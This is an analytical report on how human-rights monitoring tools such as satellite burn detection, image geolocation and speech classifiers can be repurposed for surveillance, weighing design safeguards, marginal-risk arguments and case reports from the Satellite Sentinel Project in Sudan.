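# Designing human-rights monitoring AI that resists being repurposed for surveillance

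## How rights-monitoring AI works and how it can be turned to surveillance

Rights monitoring means collecting and analysing information to detect, document or warn of human-rights abuses. UN bodies, courts, charities and newsrooms all do it. They long depended on witnesses and site visits, which fail when a government or militia closes an area. Satellite images and online videos and posts now provide some of the missing information. There are too many for any team of analysts to look through, so software helps sift them. It compares images of the same village over time, searches footage for a face or a weapon, or sorts broadcasts and posts by how likely they are to incite violence.

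The armies, police forces and armed groups that monitors watch can also use the monitors' software. A program that finds burned villages starts from a map of villages, and one that works out where a video was filmed also locates the person who filmed it. Some of the groups that want this information committed the abuses in question. Whether technical, contractual or institutional design can prevent this use depends a good deal on each tool's inputs and outputs.

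### Satellite imagery

Human analysts still do most of this work by eye. *Remote sensing analysis for documenting human rights violations* (2025), a review of 51 satellite studies published between 2006 and 2023, found that visual methods were the most common, including visual change detection, in which analysts compare images of one place over time to find what has changed. This takes very detailed images, mostly from commercial firms, and trained analysts. Few groups other than well-funded campaigns such as the Satellite Sentinel Project could pay for both.

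From 2003 onwards, government forces and allied militias destroyed thousands of villages in Darfur, in western Sudan. In *Employing Moderate Resolution Sensors in Human Rights and International Humanitarian Law Monitoring*, the geographer Andrew Marx (2013) tried a cheaper first pass at monitoring this destruction, using free images from Landsat 7, an American satellite that passes over the same spot every 16 days. Each pixel covers about 30 by 30 metres of ground, which is much larger than a hut, but a whole village fills between a few dozen and a few hundred pixels.

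He started with a US State Department database that gave the coordinates of Darfur's villages and their condition year by year. He traced the outline of each village by hand on detailed imagery. He then took 17 Landsat images from October 2000 to December 2003, corrected them for haze, masked the clouds and left out the rainy season, when fresh growth changes how the ground reflects light. In each image he averaged the darkest fifth of the village's pixels in the near-infrared, a band of light just beyond visible red. This gave each village a baseline of up to 17 numbers for how it looked when intact.

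Near-infrared works well for detecting destroyed villages because the huts are made of dead wood and straw, which reflect it well, while char and ash do not. Marx tried 16 bands and combinations of bands. A common vegetation index detected as many destroyed villages as near-infrared, but it also flagged 72% of the intact ones. A shortwave infrared band stayed steady from year to year and missed 65% of the destruction.

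When a new image arrives, the program computes the same average and compares it with the baseline:

t = (m − x) / (s / √n)

Here x is the new value, and m, s and n are the mean, standard deviation and number of the baseline values. The program flags the village as probably burned if chance alone would produce a t that large less than once in 10,000 tries. An analyst can then buy a detailed image of just that village to check.

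For 2004, Marx tested the method on 92 villages that the database listed as destroyed and 87 that it listed as undamaged. The program correctly flagged 76 of the 92 and wrongly flagged 12 of the 87, for an overall accuracy of 84%. The false-alarm rate of 14% is far above one in 10,000, partly because the formula treats the new reading as exact, even though readings of an undamaged village also vary. Marx suspected that villagers burning off nearby fields also caused some of the false alarms.

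He then ran the method on 2,666 villages destroyed between 2002 and 2008. This time he used a circle of 200 metres' radius instead of a hand-drawn outline, took all earlier images as the baseline, and applied a stricter formula, which divides by s√(1 + 1/n) to allow for scatter in the new reading. For a village with 17 earlier images, typical scatter and a starting reflectance near 0.29, the first formula requires a fall of about 0.02, while the second requires about 0.05 for a high-confidence flag. The program detected 1,757 villages (66%), 1,106 with high confidence and 651 with medium. It missed many of the others because of the way they were attacked. West of Kutum, where witnesses described looting and wrecking without fire, it found 104 of 324 destroyed villages. Near Donkey, in South Darfur, where attackers burned what they took, it found 220 of 240. The larger run included no intact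 villages, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

*A New Approach to Detecting Mass Human Rights Violations Using Satellite Imagery* (Marx, 2013) used satellite images to date the burning of villages whose locations the State Department already knew. In 39% of detections, the last intact reading and the first burned one were 16 days apart, the interval between satellite passes, though the average gap was 73 days. The dates revealed a three-month burst at the end of 2006, when four villages a day were destroyed in south-east Darfur. This was the highest rate of the war, and human-rights organisations had documented it poorly.

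Newer systems are faster and detect finer detail. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart, 2025) describes a system that uses near-daily commercial images with 3-metre pixels. A neural network compresses each square of 32 by 32 pixels into 128 numbers, and the system measures how much those numbers change between images taken before and after. A large change marks a probable fire or burn scar. Results take 24 to 30 hours, mostly spent waiting for the image. At five sites of known attacks, the system found 64% to 83% of the burned squares, and 60% to 80% of its flags were correct. All five sites had cloud-free, well-aligned images, so results would probably be worse in a working deployment.

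Image resolution is one limit on what a hostile user could learn from such systems. Marx points out that only much finer images than Landsat's reveal individual households in Darfur. But coarse data can still expose groups. In GIJN's *Using Satellite Imagery to Investigate War Crimes*, an account of a panel at a conference of investigative journalists, Yevheniia Drozdova of the Ukrainian outlet Texty describes finding Russian army camps near the border in late 2021 from radar images too coarse to show a single vehicle. A sudden change in the pattern revealed the camps, and the same kind of change could reveal a camp of displaced families.

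### Open-source investigation

Open-source investigation, often shortened to OSINT, uses publicly available material such as posts, videos, maps and registries. The field's main standard is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley. It divides an investigation into online inquiries, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. The Engine Room's *The Responsible Open Source Investigations Workbook* (2022) adds publication as a separate stage, which is sensible because the people being investigated can read the results once they are published.

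Investigators collect material by searching platforms, either by hand or with programs that copy posts in bulk. They save each item with its date, source and account name so that a court can later trace it. The Berkeley Protocol advises them to work under false online profiles, as undercover police do, and to make the profiles consistent enough to convince anyone who tries to trace them. The resulting archive contains evidence against perpetrators, along with the names, faces and habits of the people who filmed them.

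Geolocation, working out where a picture was taken, used to take hours of matching hills and minarets against maps. Software now attempts it from the pixels alone. Some programs divide the earth into cells and pick the likeliest one. Others search a database for the most similar picture and copy its coordinates. General-purpose models that accept both images and text can do it fairly well without a special database. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 5,000 street-level photos to Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, which named the right country for 66% of them. It placed 24% of a second set, 4,536 photos from Flickr, within one kilometre of the correct location. That is too inaccurate to serve as evidence, but accurate enough to give a lead to human-rights investigators or to people conducting surveillance.

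Jiang and colleagues found that specialised programs had scored higher than general models because, in most standard tests, the people who took the test photos had also taken photos in the program's reference collection. With those photographers removed, the best specialised program's score on the street-level set fell from 74% to 47%. One program, which copies the location of the most similar picture, took its best match from the same photographer 58% of the time, compared with the 32% expected if authorship made no difference. It was locating photos partly by linking pictures from the same account. This is a flaw for an investigator, but it could help someone trying to find the photographer.

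Next, face-matching software turns each face into a list of numbers and reports pairs whose lists are close together, while object recognition labels what an image contains. Neither is enough to recognise an abuse. *A Paradigm Shift* (Kalliatakis, Ehsan and McDonald-Maier, 2017) showed this with pairs of pictures in which a gun may or may not point at a victim, and a "camp" may hold refugees or children on holiday. Models have improved enormously since then, but the distinction still holds. The same paper lists what prosecutors want for linking a crime to a person, such as a soldier's face, a bulldozer driver's face or an officer's badge number. Software that can search a thousand videos for a soldier's face can also search them for a victim's face.

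Verification is the slowest part. Investigators check landmarks against satellite images, shadows against the position of the sun, and one video against others of the same event. They also have to consider who is missing from the evidence. The Berkeley Protocol warns that women who share a relative's phone may not post about sexual violence, and that such violence often happens where nobody films. An archive of public posts over-represents people who could post, and also exposes them.

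### Speech monitoring

Speech monitoring searches radio broadcasts, voice messages, videos or written posts for incitement, threats or hate speech. Speech-recognition software first transcribes any audio and timestamps each passage. The text may then be translated. A classifier, a model trained on examples that people have labelled, scores how likely each passage is to belong to a category such as "calls for violence against a group". The program ranks the passages, and human reviewers read the highest-scoring ones first. Hate-speech monitoring projects run versions of this process in several languages.

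Human reviewers are needed because most of a classifier's flags can be wrong when the content it looks for is rare. Suppose one post in a thousand incites violence, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of a million posts, it flags 900 that incite violence and 49,950 that don't, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. A rights group can work with this error rate if it reads the flagged posts before acting, but a police force that makes arrests directly from the list will mostly arrest people who incited nobody.

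Once a system has scored every post, it can rank the people who wrote them by adding up the scores for each account. Monitors have good reason to want this ranking, because a few prominent speakers may do most of the damage. A 2015 system by Chen and Neill, described by Kalliatakis and colleagues, went further by modelling Twitter as a network of several kinds of nodes and relationships and searching it for patterns that signal human-rights events. The labels in the training data determine what a ranking measures, so an operator could replace the examples of incitement with examples of criticism of the president, retrain the model, and use the rest of the system unchanged.

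### Repurposing and its five routes

Repurposing means using a monitoring system, its data or its findings to watch, find or punish the people it was meant to protect, or others like them. It can happen in at least five ways. This grouping of the evidence is the report's own, and others are possible.

1. A hostile party reads published findings. In November 2026 Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, which normally publishes detailed satellite images, withheld exact locations and pictures of damage in the Sudanese city of El Nahud because it feared for civilians there, according to Radio Dabanga's *Sudan war* (2026).
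2. The custodian, meaning the organisation that holds the data and decides who may use it, shares the records, or someone seizes or leaks them. A raid on a documentation group's office could hand the police every witness's name in an afternoon.
3. Someone supplies the tool or service to a state. *Remote sensing analysis for documenting human rights violations* notes that commercial satellite companies serve armies and human-rights groups in the same wars.
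4. Someone copies the model or code and adapts it. Atwal and colleagues built their Sudan system by reworking RaVAEn, a program for spotting floods, landslides and other disasters, on a machine with a single graphics processor.
5. The operator's funder or mandate changes. In Raymond (2026), in *Written Testimony*, to a British parliamentary committee, the Yale lab's director, Nathaniel Raymond, recalls that it turned down further US State Department money in January 2024 so that it could warn independently about the threat to the city of El Fasher.

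These examples show how monitoring AI could be turned to surveillance, but none is a documented case of harm. The Yale lab took precautions, the disaster software was put to humanitarian use, and the raid is hypothetical. The risks also require different safeguards. Encrypting a witness archive would not prevent misuse of a map that is already public, nor would a careful publication policy prevent misuse of a copied program.

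Whether others can copy a model depends on how its developer releases it. A model's abilities lie in its weights, the parameters it learned in training. If the developer publishes them, which is called releasing open weights, anyone can run and alter the model, and nobody can withdraw copies that have already been downloaded. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a new task, often with far less data than the original training took. With hosted access, people use the model through a service that its owner controls and never receive a copy, so the owner can refuse customers or cut them off.

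Function creep is the gradual spread of a system or dataset to uses beyond its original purpose. It can happen without bad intent at any step. Suppose a group films ruined homes for a war-crimes case. It lets an aid agency use the footage to plan shelter, the agency passes it to a ministry that handles land claims, and the ministry shares it with the police, who use it to see who has come back. Each handover had a reason, but only the last was repurposing, because it turned the footage against the people in it. In deliberate misuse, by contrast, someone knows the original purpose and acts against it, as when an officer uses a damage map to track down survivors.

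The classic remedy for function creep is purpose limitation, the rule that data or tools may be used only for the purpose stated when they were collected or supplied. The Berkeley Protocol similarly calls on organisations to decide, before they collect any data, who may see it, who may receive it and when to delete it. Such rules work only on people who intend to follow them, so they do not protect the archive from theft by an army.

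Ideally, a monitoring system would help hold powerful actors to account without adding to their ability to watch or harm people. Marx's flags come fairly close. The world learns a lot from a public notice, weeks later, that a village burned, but the militia that burned it learns little. However, the full output also includes the coordinates of villages that still stand, which a commander planning the next raid might want. Reports of damage are about as backward-looking as monitoring gets, yet in the El Nahud decision the lab still judged them dangerous while civilians remained and an army was approaching.

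Whether a monitoring system can be turned to surveillance depends on its algorithm, on what the operator releases, how soon and in how much detail, and on what the hostile party already knows. An air force with its own satellites gains little from a site flagged in Landsat images, while a militia without them might gain more. The risk also depends on who holds the intermediate products, such as the village list, account names and unpublished images, which usually reveal more than the finished report.

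### What each kind of evidence can show

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether design can prevent repurposing, and each is useful for different questions. Theoretical argument can show that a safeguard will fail no matter what its builders do, or that it could work under stated conditions. Finding out how often those conditions hold in a war requires observation.

A well-documented case proves that a monitoring system can be repurposed in a particular way and shows how it happened. Case reports can't establish how often this happens, because nobody has counted all the monitoring systems in use and states that exploit one have every reason to keep quiet. Causes are also hard to establish. If an army strikes a place the day after a report names it, the report may have guided the strike, or the army may already have had the target. Documentation is also uneven across countries. None of the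 51 satellite studies in the 2025 review covered Mali, Burkina Faso or Yemen, despite heavy loss of life there, and there is little reason to expect misuse to be documented more evenly than the abuses themselves.

Enforcement records concern contracts, licences and export rules. When a supplier cuts off a customer for breaking an acceptable-use clause, a term that forbids named uses, the record shows that somebody noticed the breach and that the supplier could and would act. A clean record is harder to interpret, because it may mean that customers complied or that no one was in a position to check.

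Cryptographic proofs offer the strongest but narrowest guarantees. A proof might establish that the only information a server can obtain about a set of files is how many match a list. This guarantee holds against every attacker covered by the proof's assumptions, but it does not protect against an official who forces the key-holder to hand over the key, or against harm caused by revealing the number of matches.

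Laboratory experiments can measure things that proofs leave out, such as how much effort it takes to retrain a restricted model for a forbidden task. Their results apply only to the attacks and test data that the researchers chose. For example, the specialised geolocation program lost more than a third of its score when its reference collection no longer included the test photographers. Similarly, a safeguard that survives ten attacks may fail against an eleventh that nobody tried, although one successful attack is enough to show that it can fail.

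## Theoretical arguments on whether monitoring can be separated from surveillance

Scholars and practitioners disagree about what makes a monitoring tool dangerous. Some blame the algorithm, some blame how the operator releases the results, and some blame the unequal power between those who monitor and the people they monitor. Others conclude that nobody should build certain tools.

### Algorithms that serve any purpose

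Many Sudanese villages consist of tukels, traditional huts with conical or pyramidal roofs. In the 2010s Nathaniel Raymond, who now directs the Yale lab, worked with a team that wanted to count burned tukels faster. In *Tracking atrocities in Sudan*, an interview with The Record, he describes how they inverted an algorithm that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used to find craters on the Moon and Mars, so that it found roofs instead. This presumably worked because craters and conical roofs are both round, but sunlight from one side brightens the far half of a crater and the near half of a roof.

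An algorithm for studying planets was thus used to document arson, but it could also help attackers. As with Marx's villages, counting the burned huts also shows which ones still stand, and any change that made the roof-finding step more useful to rescuers would make it more useful to attackers too.

The same is true of most computer vision. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) introduced a fast program that draws boxes around objects in pictures and labels them. On its last page, Redmon and Farhadi hoped such detectors would be used for things like counting zebras in a national park, but pointed out that much of the field's money came from the military and from companies that harvest personal data. The US Office of Naval Research and Google had funded their own work. *Mission Critical* (Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues, 2024) notes that satellite-imagery models for assessing damage after natural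 disasters also have military applications. General-purpose language models are even more flexible, and users have already asked ChatGPT to help build a protest-monitoring tool.

This argument is right about algorithms, but a roof finder is of little use without recent images, someone who can run it and someone who understands the results. Early in their work on Sudan, Raymond and his colleagues saw what they thought was a large body of infantry moving through a mountain pass towards a village. An analyst from a satellite company told them it was longhorn cattle. The team had studied maps in anthropology books from the 1930s and 1950s to learn where herders moved in each season, and Raymond later spent his free time in South Sudan visiting tukels to see from the ground what he had been looking at from above. Armies, militias and charities differ widely in their access to images and skilled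 people, so the same program may be very useful to one and almost useless to another.

### How much a tool adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes judging the release of an AI model by its marginal risk, the extra risk compared with existing tools or some other baseline. An analyst first identifies the threat, the likely attackers and their resources. They then set out the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that the model adds to the risk, how easily new defences could counter it, and the assumptions behind the analysis. Only one of the seven earlier misuse studies that the paper assessed covered every step.

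The core of the argument fits in one line:

added harm = p × (C₁ − C₀)

Here p is the probability that a hostile party adopts the tool, and C₀ and C₁ are the party's capability without and with it. Suppose capability means the number of targets, out of 100 in a district, that the party can locate. The targets are villages for a roof finder and witnesses for an archive of testimony. The numbers below are invented.

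| Adopter and tool | p | C₀ | C₁ | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-equipped state, roof finder | 0.9 | 95 | 97 | 1.8 |
| Poorly equipped militia, roof finder | 0.2 | 30 | 70 | 8 |
| Militia without a technician, roof finder | 0.2 | 30 | 32 | 0.4 |
| Well-equipped state, witness archive | 0.5 | 5 | 95 | 45 |

The state is much more likely than the militia to use the roof finder, but it gains only two villages because it already has satellites and analysts. The militia gains 40 villages if it has a technician, but only two if it doesn't, because it can then do little with the program.

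*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains this pattern. Publication helps an attacker most in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", where the attacker is skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it alone. The zone depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight may help even a very capable actor, while code mainly helps less capable ones, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training. The witness archive is an extreme case because even the best-equipped state gains a lot from it, since satellites can't show who spoke to investigators.

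The result depends heavily on its inputs. A militia fighting in its home district might already know 90 of the 100 villages, so a roof finder would add little. Locating a village also does not always lead to harming the people in it. Suppose the state, which has aircraft, attacks half of the extra villages it locates, while the militia attacks one in twenty. The expected number of extra attacks is then 0.9 for the state and 0.4 for the militia, which reverses their order. Anyone who calls a tool safe because states already have better ones assumes that a strong army would do little damage with a small gain.

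The baseline also shifts with each release. Suppose five groups release tools one after another, and each raises the militia's capability by eight villages, from 30 to 70 in all. Each group can correctly calculate that it added 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which looks tolerable, but together they added 8. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises unnoticed because every developer measures from a baseline that has already moved. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

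A comparison made on the day of release can also go out of date. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that only copies cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but later fine-tuning can weaken its protections. It also finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with these baseline capabilities.

The formula also leaves out the people a tool protects. A rights group deciding whether to release a roof finder needs an estimate of lives saved to weigh against the added harm. Raymond told The Record that he had not found a method for measuring whether satellite monitoring protects anyone. For now, such groups have to guess at both the lives saved and the added harm.

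### Building the purpose in

Even if an algorithm can serve anyone, the people who build a system around it choose what it looks for, how precisely it reports, how long they wait before releasing results and who receives them. Longo (2026) studies drone swarms for disaster response in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*. He observes that data, algorithms and categories migrate between civil and military uses, and concludes that engineers and institutions have to build in purpose limitation from the start. Early choices matter because organisations turn them into routines. If a screen shows certain alerts first, staff write their procedures and training around those alerts, and the choice can persist for years.

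Each of these choices changes a term in the formula. Restricting the recipients lowers p. If the owner of the roof finder offers only hosted access and vets customers, the militia's chance of using it might fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and the added harm from 8 to 0.8. Blurring the output lowers C₁. If the tool reports only which part of a district has burned, the militia might locate 40 villages with it instead of 70, which would reduce the added harm to 2. Delay also lowers C₁ if the people have moved by the time the results appear. The choice of target determines what the tool can find, so a detector that recognises only munitions finds weapons rather than people.

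Monitors have to make some of these choices anyway because of the limits of satellites. As Rolf and colleagues explain, the WorldView-3 satellite takes images with pixels 30 centimetres across, but each image covers a small area and the satellite photographs any one place infrequently. MODIS, a sensor that covers vast areas every day, has pixels 500 metres across. A monitor who used only MODIS could not reveal an individual hut, even by accident.

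Each restriction also limits what the system can do for the people it is meant to serve. In May 2011 Sudan's army attacked Abyei, a region on the border with what is now South Sudan. For two to three weeks beforehand, Raymond's team had watched the army build roads for tanks and burn villages, and had publicly warned that an attack was coming. A rule that delayed every release by three weeks would have prevented the warning. A delay is much better suited to documenting past crimes than to early warning.

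Restricting who receives a monitor's findings can also conflict with its purpose. In 2023 the Yale lab supplied the US State Department with analysis for ceasefire talks between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting it. Raymond valued such products partly because several parties to a conflict could receive them as a basis for negotiation. The intended readers then include the people a cautious custodian would most want to exclude. Raymond described a constant responsibility to let alleged perpetrators know they were being watched without giving them an intelligence advantage.

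Some of these restrictions also survive a loss of control better than others. A thief who takes the original images can ignore the blurring and the delay, whereas a copied munition detector still finds only munitions unless someone retrains it. Longo also warns that logs, reviews and authorisations may demonstrate control without supporting anyone's judgement. His own project develops the same drone swarms for armed forces and first responders, which shows how hard it can be to separate monitoring from surveillance.

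### The satellite gaze and the state

A monitor must be independent enough to choose its target, level of detail and recipient, and Rothe and Shim (2018) doubt that it is. In *Sensing the ground*, they argue that satellite activism reinforces the state's gaze, although it is often described as a challenge to states, which once had sole access to satellite imagery. They studied human-rights projects by Amnesty International and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), along with environmental monitoring. In their examples, every state under observation was in the Global South and the watchers were influential organisations from the Global North, a pattern they call neocolonial.

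Much of what is known about the field supports them. Marx's list of Darfur villages came from the US State Department, for which the Yale lab also worked. Governments also regulate what commercial satellite companies may sell. Rothe and Shim cite the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, a US law that at the time kept high-resolution images of Israel off the commercial market. The AAAS could use satellite images to document destroyed civilian areas in Lebanon, but equally detailed images of the Israeli side of the border were not for sale.

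Their argument combines a claim about selection with one about power. The claim about selection has exceptions. Rothe and Shim mention an archaeologist who used Google Earth to study the American prison camp at Guantánamo Bay, and they cite an AAAS report on the war in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. More recently, the Yale lab documented Russia's systematic relocation of thousands of Ukrainian children. The tendency still looks real, and it matters for fairness because governments that can restrict images of their own or an ally's territory are harder to hold to account.

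The claim about power is harder to assess, partly because it's unclear which state gains. A map of burned villages that confirms Washington's view of Sudan may strengthen American influence without helping Sudan's army find anyone. These outcomes are very different for a family in Darfur, and only helping the army is repurposing. Rothe and Shim's argument does show how greater American influence could lead to repurposing. A monitor that depends on a government for money, images or permission may have to hand over its findings when that government's interests change. The Yale lab refused further State Department money, which shows that such dependence is not inevitable.

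In *The politics of pixels*, Bennett, Chen and colleagues (2022) review the wider criticism of the satellite gaze and reach a less pessimistic conclusion. They propose a "critical remote sensing" that includes scientific work by people who take account of the power involved in producing, analysing and using satellite images.

### Watching the powerful

Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003), in *Sousveillance*, defend watching as a way to resist power. They coined the word from the French *sous*, "below", and *veiller*, "to watch", to describe people observing those in authority instead of being observed by organisations. George Holliday did this when he filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King in 1991. Another of their examples, residents putting satellite pictures of occupying troops on the internet, is close to rights monitoring.

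On this view, monitoring and surveillance differ in kind because they affect power differently. Police can arrest the people they film, while someone who films the police can only show others what they did. In 2001 Mann and his students staged five performances in the streets and shops of a Canadian city, wearing cameras that were sometimes visible and sometimes hidden. Passers-by mostly didn't mind being filmed by another ordinary person, but staff responsible for surveillance generally objected, most strongly in places with many cameras of their own, such as casinos and jewellery shops. The performances had no controls, but they suggest that the people in charge of the cameras saw a difference between the two activities.

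Mann and colleagues also distrust the safeguards that purpose limitation relies on. They consider legal rules on how long an organisation may keep footage, or who it may share it with, as much a "pacifier" as a solution, because the organisation still has the footage. They would rather give the people being watched the means to watch the organisation in turn.

The standard reply is that the tools do not distinguish powerful people from powerless ones. A camera aimed at soldiers at a checkpoint also records the drivers they stop, and face-matching software works equally well on both. Power also shifts, since a militia may control a town one month and flee it the next, and the conscript in a video may later be a deserter in hiding. The performances support this reply. Passers-by became more tolerant and deferred to authority when the person wearing the equipment seemed more official, but the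 equipment worked the same way whether the wearer seemed to be an official or a fellow shopper.

The reply narrows what can be claimed for sousveillance but doesn't refute it. Watching from below does differ from watching from above, but the difference lies in who holds the footage and what they can do with it, so it disappears when the police seize the camera. Mann and colleagues accept a related point, that if everyone watches everyone, the result may only serve those who already hold power. Although a rights group can practise sousveillance, it can't build a camera or a search program that will only ever watch the powerful.

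### Refusing to build

One option is not to build a tool if its purpose depends on who holds it and nobody can guarantee who that will be. In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, Stark (2019), then a researcher at Microsoft, makes this case about face recognition. Stark calls the technology "intrinsically socially toxic, regardless of the intentions of its makers" and wants to ban it for almost all practical purposes.

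Stark objects mainly to turning faces into numbers at all, however accurately it is done. He argues that sorting bodies by number has long been a way of inventing racial categories and ranking people by them, and that face recognition will push any society towards racism.

Stark adds practical reasons from the scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger. People can't easily hide or change their faces. Governments already have databases that match faces to names, such as those for driving licences, and cameras are cheap and widespread. He weighs these dangers against the benefits that supporters claim for public safety, consumer convenience and online identity checks, and finds that those benefits are small or available by other methods. He leaves room for rare exceptions under strict control, as with plutonium in space probes, and suggests that aids for visually impaired people might qualify.

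Stark does not weigh the use that matters most to rights monitors, which is finding a known perpetrator in thousands of hours of video. His test is whether another method would work as well. Human reviewers might do as well with a small archive but probably can't with a very large one, in which case a complete ban would leave some crimes unproven. Investigators might argue that they deserve an exception too, but they would have to show that their archive and software were as secure as Stark's comparison with plutonium implies they should be.

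His argument also covers only some monitoring tools. A tool that finds roofs doesn't classify bodies, so the objection about race mostly doesn't apply. The practical reasons apply better, since villagers can't hide their village from a satellite, lists of villages already exist, and images are getting cheaper. Rolf and colleagues add that people have no clear way to refuse the collection of satellite data about their land or its use in training models. These are good reasons for caution with village maps, though the maps also offer larger benefits than unlocking a phone does.

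Under the formula, one group's refusal to build a tool achieves little if hostile parties can get an equivalent elsewhere, since C₀ is then already close to C₁. Refusal therefore works best when a whole field does it, which is why *When not to design, build, or deploy* (Biega, Fish and colleagues, 2020) connects the question to how societies decide together which technologies they want. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) describes a precedent in architecture. In 2020, after a campaign that had begun in 2003, the American Institute of Architects told its members that they could no longer design execution chambers or cells meant for long periods of isolation. Such a ban would be harder to enforce among software developers, because a prison is large and takes years to build, while anyone with a computer can copy a face-matching program in minutes.

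### What each argument predicts

If algorithms are not tied to a particular purpose, retraining a model built for one task to do a forbidden one should take much less effort than training a new model from scratch. A narrow model that still could not do the forbidden task after determined retraining would be strong evidence against this view.

Those who think designers can build a system that serves only its intended purpose should expect harm to occur mostly where a custodian released precise locations quickly and to anyone. Reports of attacks should seldom involve findings that were coarse, delayed or restricted. If armies make good use of blurred and outdated maps, the case for these restrictions is weak.

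Rothe and Shim's argument implies that states will gain access to monitoring more often through funding, supply and regulation than through theft, and that suppliers will cut off weak or distant governments more readily than their own. A record of American companies enforcing their contracts against American agencies would count against the argument. The sousveillance view instead implies that the danger begins when data or equipment changes hands, as when police seize an archive, even if the software stays the same.

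If Stark is right, safeguards on face recognition will fail even when the custodian means well. Refusal is more effective when more companies take part, so one company's withdrawal should mostly send its customers to competitors, while a field-wide ban should reduce use.

The marginal-contribution formula predicts that different actors will misuse monitoring in different ways. Well-equipped states should appear mainly in cases involving names, messages and testimony, which they could not easily have collected themselves. Poorly equipped groups should gain more from maps and ready-made software. But militias rarely disclose how they choose targets, so a shortage of documented militia cases would be weak evidence against the prediction.

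## Case reports on satellite monitoring of armed conflict

From December 2010 to June 2012, a Harvard team working on the Satellite Sentinel Project monitored the border between Sudan and what became South Sudan. It published images of army bases, burned villages and displaced people while the fighting was still going on. These releases were precise, fast and public, so they should have done a lot of damage if those qualities are what make monitoring dangerous. The project is one of the better-documented cases because its staff later wrote frankly about the results.

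### The Satellite Sentinel Project

The actor George Clooney and the activist John Prendergast visited the disputed region of Abyei in October 2010, three months before southern Sudan voted on independence. Clooney wondered why anyone could look at his house on Google Earth but not at the border. The Satellite Sentinel Project launched on 29 December 2010 to deter a return to full-scale civil war, according to *Making the World a Witness*, Harvard's report on the project's first 18 months. Clooney's charity paid about two million dollars, and the satellite company DigitalGlobe donated the images. Student volunteers did much of the analysis, and the team published 28 reports.

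*While We Watched* (Raymond, Davies and colleagues, 2013), the staff's own assessment, describes how the team gave every news item and account from the ground a date and coordinates, then laid these over recent images. They pointed the satellites next at places where several reports clustered. They also aimed at areas that aid workers and peacekeepers couldn't enter, because troops were probably gathering there. Nathaniel Raymond, who ran the operation, told The Record that they did all of this by hand and plotted the range of bombers with string on a laminated map. Nobody could check the results on the ground, so the team never reported "a tank", only an object "consistent with" a particular type of tank.

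Human-rights groups had mostly used satellites to document attacks after they happened. With images arriving quickly, the team could also look for preparations, such as new fortifications or the heavy trucks that carry tanks. Raymond and colleagues call this a shift from a "documentation posture" to a "detection posture". The shift changed the risks, because an image of tanks heading for a village is useful to opposing forces as well as to the villagers. The staff realised that the warring parties were reading their reports, and they had to weigh how each side might use them.

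Abyei was the analysts' clearest success at prediction. Between January and April 2011 they reported that Sudan's army was building raised, all-weather roads towards the region from its divisional headquarters at Muglad, through areas without major oil production. The army also built a fuelling station at the Muglad airstrip and later stationed attack helicopters there. In March, forces aligned with the government burned three villages. Sudan's government denied that it had recently sent troops into Abyei, but the commander of the UN mission said that both sides had militarised it. On 19 May southern forces reportedly ambushed a Sudanese army convoy and its UN escort. Two days later Sudan's army took Abyei town. The analysts estimated that about a third of the town's homes and municipal buildings had been razed.

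The analysts had correctly predicted the attacker and the target, though they could not have foreseen the ambush from roads and fuel tanks. Accounts of how much notice they gave vary. Raymond told The Record it was two to three weeks. Charlie Clements, the Harvard human-rights director who led the project overall, said six weeks in a press release carried by The World (2012). Harvard's report claims nearly two months. These figures may be counted from different reports, since the project issued reports on Abyei 60, 44 and 26 days before the town fell.

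The project initially released each report at about 7am East Africa time, through news bureaus in the region, to try to reach people in danger. The staff's assessment gives no figure for how many people heard a warning or moved because of one. The staff concluded that the evidence doesn't show that the project changed the consequences for armed groups or governments. Their conclusion is more believable than Clements's earlier claim that the team "changed the course of history", partly because they had every reason to want a more favorable one. They thought governments had better intelligence, and that Clooney and Prendergast's campaigning against Sudan's leaders made the reports look biased.

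### How armed groups may have used the reports

The best evidence that commanders read the project's reports comes from *Crisis Mapping Needs an Ethical Compass* (Global Brief, 2012), in which Raymond and two colleagues write that Sudanese forces camouflaged or covered their vehicles soon after the project revealed their position. In one case in 2011, helicopter gunships apparently left an airbase within three hours of a report's release, on a day when the government denounced the project twice. The timing suggests a response to the report, though the helicopters may have left for other reasons. It's harder to say whether anyone was safer afterwards, because the gunships may have moved further from their targets or only to somewhere the analysts weren't looking.

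In June 2011 Sudan's army attacked Kadugli, the capital of South Kordofan, and thousands of people took shelter at the edge of a UN compound. The project confirmed this from satellite images in a report of 18 June. The people later disappeared, and their whereabouts were still unknown when Harvard published its account. Witnesses said that the Central Reserve Police had harassed, kidnapped and killed people at the compound. The police had a base right next to it and could see the crowd, so they can't have learned much from the images, even though the case resembles what monitors fear most, which is that their images will help attackers find civilians.

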